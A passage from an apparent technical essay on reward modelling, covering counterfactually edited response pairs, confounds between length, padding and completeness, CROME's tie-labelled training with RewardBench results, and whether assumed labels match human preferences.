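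| Incomplete | Blot the stain with a clean cloth, then rinse the shirt in cold water. | Red wine is one of the hardest stains to deal with, and it's frustrating when it lands on a favourite shirt. The good news is that you can often save it if you act quickly, so don't panic. Start by taking a clean cloth and blotting the stain gently. Once you've done that, rinse the whole shirt very thoroughly in plenty of cold water. |

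The short complete answer is the hardest to write because it has fewer than three words per step. It reads like a note, and it leaves out why rubbing and heat are bad and how long to leave the detergent on. If we had required those details, no 14-word answer would have counted as complete.

A writer can easily produce the long incomplete answer, but only by padding it with sympathy and reassurance. This padding adds nothing useful, whereas the extra words in the long complete answer explain the steps.

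Varying length this way can mislead if the writer lengthens complete answers with explanations and incomplete ones with padding. Suppose that 50 extra words by themselves lower an answer's reward by 1, explanations raise it by 1.5, and padding lowers it by a further 0.5. Labellers would choose the longer answer 62% of the time when both answers are complete, and 18% of the time when both are incomplete. A researcher who recorded only length and completeness would conclude that people like length in complete answers and dislike it in incomplete ones. But length itself lowers the reward by 1 in both cases, and the apparent interaction comes from what the writer added.

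The writer could remove the false interaction by lengthening both answers with explanations. But length would then always come with explanation, and the labels would show only their combined gain of 0.5. Length can't vary entirely alone, because extra words always add some kind of content. A better design would lengthen some answers with explanations and others with padding, and record explanation and padding as separate attributes.

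Published edits have similar side effects. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a response made longer. The original lists three benefits of exercise in ten words. The 41-word version also recommends at least 30 minutes a day and mentions cortisol, which makes it more specific and more technical.

### Keeping the edits small

Several methods from 2026 try to limit what the editor changes. *RewardExplainer* (2026) starts from two responses that a reward model scores differently. A language model finds a behaviour that is clearly present in the higher-scoring response and weak or absent in the other, and quotes the passages that show it. The editor then uses those passages to remove the behaviour from one response or add it to the other. It is instructed to keep everything else as close to the original as possible, including length and, to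 guard against the typo problem, any errors.

The editing instructions in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs* (2026) likewise ask for small changes that keep both responses coherent, and require the editor to explain each change. *DynaCF* (2026) uses simple substitutions and formatting rules instead of free rewriting, and keeps only versions close enough to the original. For mathematics and code, the edit must also preserve elements such as numbers. Rules like these can change surface features but can't add what is missing from an incomplete answer.

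*Gumbel Machine* (2026) generates alternative versions of student writing by controlling the random noise used in sampling. Four human evaluators rated its texts closer to the originals than texts from a model told to make minimal edits.

A team can also measure the side effects that remain. *Compared to What?* (2026) covers baselines for this kind of test. A simple baseline is to reword responses without deliberately changing any attribute. If this rewording changes 15% of preferences and editing the tone changes 18%, most of the apparent effect of tone may come from rewording.

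### Training a reward model on edited pairs

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) uses edited responses as training data. Its method, CROME, has a language model list the attributes that should determine an answer's quality, such as factual accuracy. It then rewrites answers from UltraFeedback to make them better or worse on one attribute at a time. CROME labels each improved answer as preferred to its original, and each original as preferred to its worsened version.

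The researchers recognise that these edits change other things too. If making an answer clearer also makes it longer, the reward model may learn to reward length. CROME therefore takes pairs of answers, both edited and original, and places them under an unrelated question, where neither answer is any use. It labels these pairs as ties. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the two predicted rewards, each tie adds

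$$-\tfrac12\big[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\big]$$

to the loss. This is smallest at $\Delta = 0$, so the reward model learns to ignore differences that remain when the content is irrelevant. Before training, CROME also drops the artificial pairs that an ordinary reward model already gets right with confidence.

The table shows accuracy on RewardBench for Bradley-Terry reward models based on Gemma-2-9B. RRM is an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons.

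| Training method | Average | Chat | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original pairs only | 79.1% | 97.3% | 58.9% | 69.3% | 91.2% |
| RRM | 83.5% | 97.2% | 69.2% | 73.1% | 94.4% |
| CROME | 85.5% | 96.3% | 65.8% | 84.1% | 95.7% |

Most of CROME's advantage over RRM comes from safety, and it does worse than RRM on both chat categories. Bradley-Terry models based on Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-2B also gained most on safety or reasoning and lost a point or two on ordinary chat. A Gemma-2-9B model that reads both responses together instead of scoring each separately had a larger average gain, 5.3 points.

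CROME also did better than RRM on 21 of 23 kinds of superficial change, such as paraphrasing or adding irrelevant text. In another test, each reward model picked the best of 32 responses. GPT-4 judged CROME's pick better 45% of the time and RRM's 22%, and the rest were ties. When a weaker open model, Gemma-3-27B, did the editing, CROME's gain over RRM on RewardBench fell from 5.3 points to 2.6.

Training without the tie-labelled pairs gave worse results, which suggests that side effects were a problem. The paper's theorem does not account for these side effects because it assumes that changing a quality attribute never changes a superficial one.

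Labelling a long and a short answer as tied also assumes that people don't care about length, and it trains the reward model to ignore length. In our earlier example, people choose a short complete answer over a long complete one 88% of the time, and the tie labels would push the model's prediction of that rate towards 50%. Nobody asked people whether they consider two irrelevant answers equal, and many might prefer the shorter one.

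### Labels from people and labels from the edit

RLCD and CROME both assign labels according to how they made the responses. Those labels train the reward model to favor what the developers want. They contain no information about what people prefer, because they would be the same whatever people thought.

Suppose 100 people compare a short complete answer with a long complete one, and 88 choose the short one. With our usual coding, the estimated weight on length is

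$$\hat w_L = -\tfrac12 \log\frac{0.88}{0.12} \approx -1.$$

If the team instead assumes that the short answer always wins, the likelihood keeps rising as the weight on length becomes more negative. The final weight then depends on when the team stops training or how heavily it penalises large weights, so assumed labels can't show how much completeness people would give up for a shorter answer.

A developer can reasonably assume the label when setting a standard. A team doesn't need a survey to decide that an answer with a false claim should rank below the same answer without it. Bharadwaj and colleagues' results suggest that assumptions about taste are riskier. They used RATE's double rewriting to make pairs that differed mainly in length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. For each attribute, they collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs and took the majority verdict.

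Reward models and people disagreed on about 15% of the list-formatting pairs and on more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. The reward models strongly favoured lists, so people must mostly have preferred them too. A team that considered lists superficial and always labelled them as losing would have mislabelled most of these pairs. People split about evenly on flattery, while language models acting as judges chose the flattering version 75–85% of the time.

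Bharadwaj and colleagues then fine-tuned reward models on new edited pairs, always labelling the version with more of the unwanted attribute as the loser. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and their accuracy on RewardBench stayed about the same. The assumed labels helped overall, but for flattery they contradict about half of people's own verdicts. A developer might still want flattery to always lose, because users can enjoy flattery that misleads them. That would be a decision about how the model should behave, and the human labels can be used to measure how far it departs from what people chose.

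RATE and *RewardExplainer* have a reward model score the edited responses, so they measure the reward model's preferences. A team that wants to measure people's preferences has to show people the edited pairs.

### Options that make little sense

People may not be able to judge artificial options reliably. Eric Baum and Kevin Lang reported this problem in 1992 in *Query Learning Can Work Poorly When a Human Oracle Is Used*. They were training a neural network to recognise handwritten digits, using an algorithm that constructed images for people to label. The algorithm often produced blurs somewhere between a 5 and a 7. Reliable labels for these would have been informative, but people couldn't provide them, and the attempt failed.

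An algorithm that chooses the most informative point in an embedding and turns it into text could fail in the same way. Editing ordinary sentences is safer because someone can read the result and discard it if it makes no sense.

Conjoint researchers have long worried about implausible profiles, but the evidence is fairly reassuring. In *Conjoint Analysis on Objects with Environmentally Correlated Attributes*, Moore and Holbrook (1990) ran three experiments comparing the realism and predictive power of an orthogonal design with those of a design whose attributes were correlated, though less strongly than in real products. In their subtitle, they call the importance of representative design "questionable". *Implausible alternatives in eliciting multi-attribute value functions* reports that people who evaluated implausible options gave more consistent answers, though consistent answers can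 still predict real choices poorly. Later eye-tracking experiments used profiles of political candidates and immigrants, including doctors without the education a doctor needs. Odd combinations had only small and inconsistent effects on what people looked at and chose.

These findings may not fully apply to text. A conjoint profile is usually a table, so a respondent can read each row separately and miss a conflict between two rows. Someone reading a padded answer that omits the main point may notice the padding before anything else.

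A team can reduce the problem by using fewer odd pairs. In the two-attribute example, let $q$ be the share of comparisons between a short complete answer and a long incomplete one, with the rest comparing the two common types. The D-efficiency is $2\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, so a study with odd pairs in only a fifth of its comparisons is still 80% as efficient as an even split. If long incomplete answers seem too strange to use, the team can leave them out, much as Steckel and colleagues left out unbelievable cars, and accept the 58% efficiency of the other three types.

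### Attributes that nobody named

A conjoint profile shows only the attributes the researcher put in it, so a laptop study can leave out colour, though respondents may still imagine one. But a text always has a tone, a structure and a level of detail, whether or not the researcher thought of them. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, who call for targeted interventions on responses, warn that omitting an attribute that affects rewards will bias the estimates for the others.

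Editing helps control for attributes that nobody listed, because both versions come from the same text and share most of them. The team has to name what it wants to change, but not everything it wants to hold constant. This doesn't work when the edit changes an unlisted attribute every time, as when every shortened answer also becomes blunt. The labels would then reflect the combined effect of brevity and bluntness, and collecting more labels wouldn't separate the two. Using several editors with different styles would help, as would asking labellers why they chose as they did.

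Correcting only the attributes a team has thought of can also cause new problems. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that reducing a reward model's reliance on one superficial attribute can redirect optimisation towards others. It cites earlier work in which balancing length in the training data, or modelling length separately, made reward models less accurate overall and more than doubled their failures on prompts where people favoured the longer response. Those longer responses may have been better because they contained more, in which case suppressing length removed some of the credit for content.

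### Text the policy wouldn't write

Edited responses are off-policy, so they may not resemble what the trained model produces, and a reward model might learn to recognise editing instead of the intended attribute. If the edited version always wins, the editor's style predicts every label. RATE avoids this by putting both versions in a pair through the editor. CROME's edited answers win when the edit improves them and lose when it makes them worse, so equal numbers of each would stop the editor's style from predicting the winner.

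A team can also use edited pairs to learn how people judge answers that its current policy rarely gives. This is more useful if training will make those answers common, as it did for short complete answers at $\beta = 0.1$, than if the policy will never write anything similar. To check how well the results apply to ordinary samples, the team can fit weights to people's labels on edited pairs and use them to predict choices between ordinary samples, again allowing a different scale for each kind of pair. If the predictions are still poor, people may be reacting to something in the edited text that ordinary responses lack, or the list of attributes may omit one that matters in ordinary responses.
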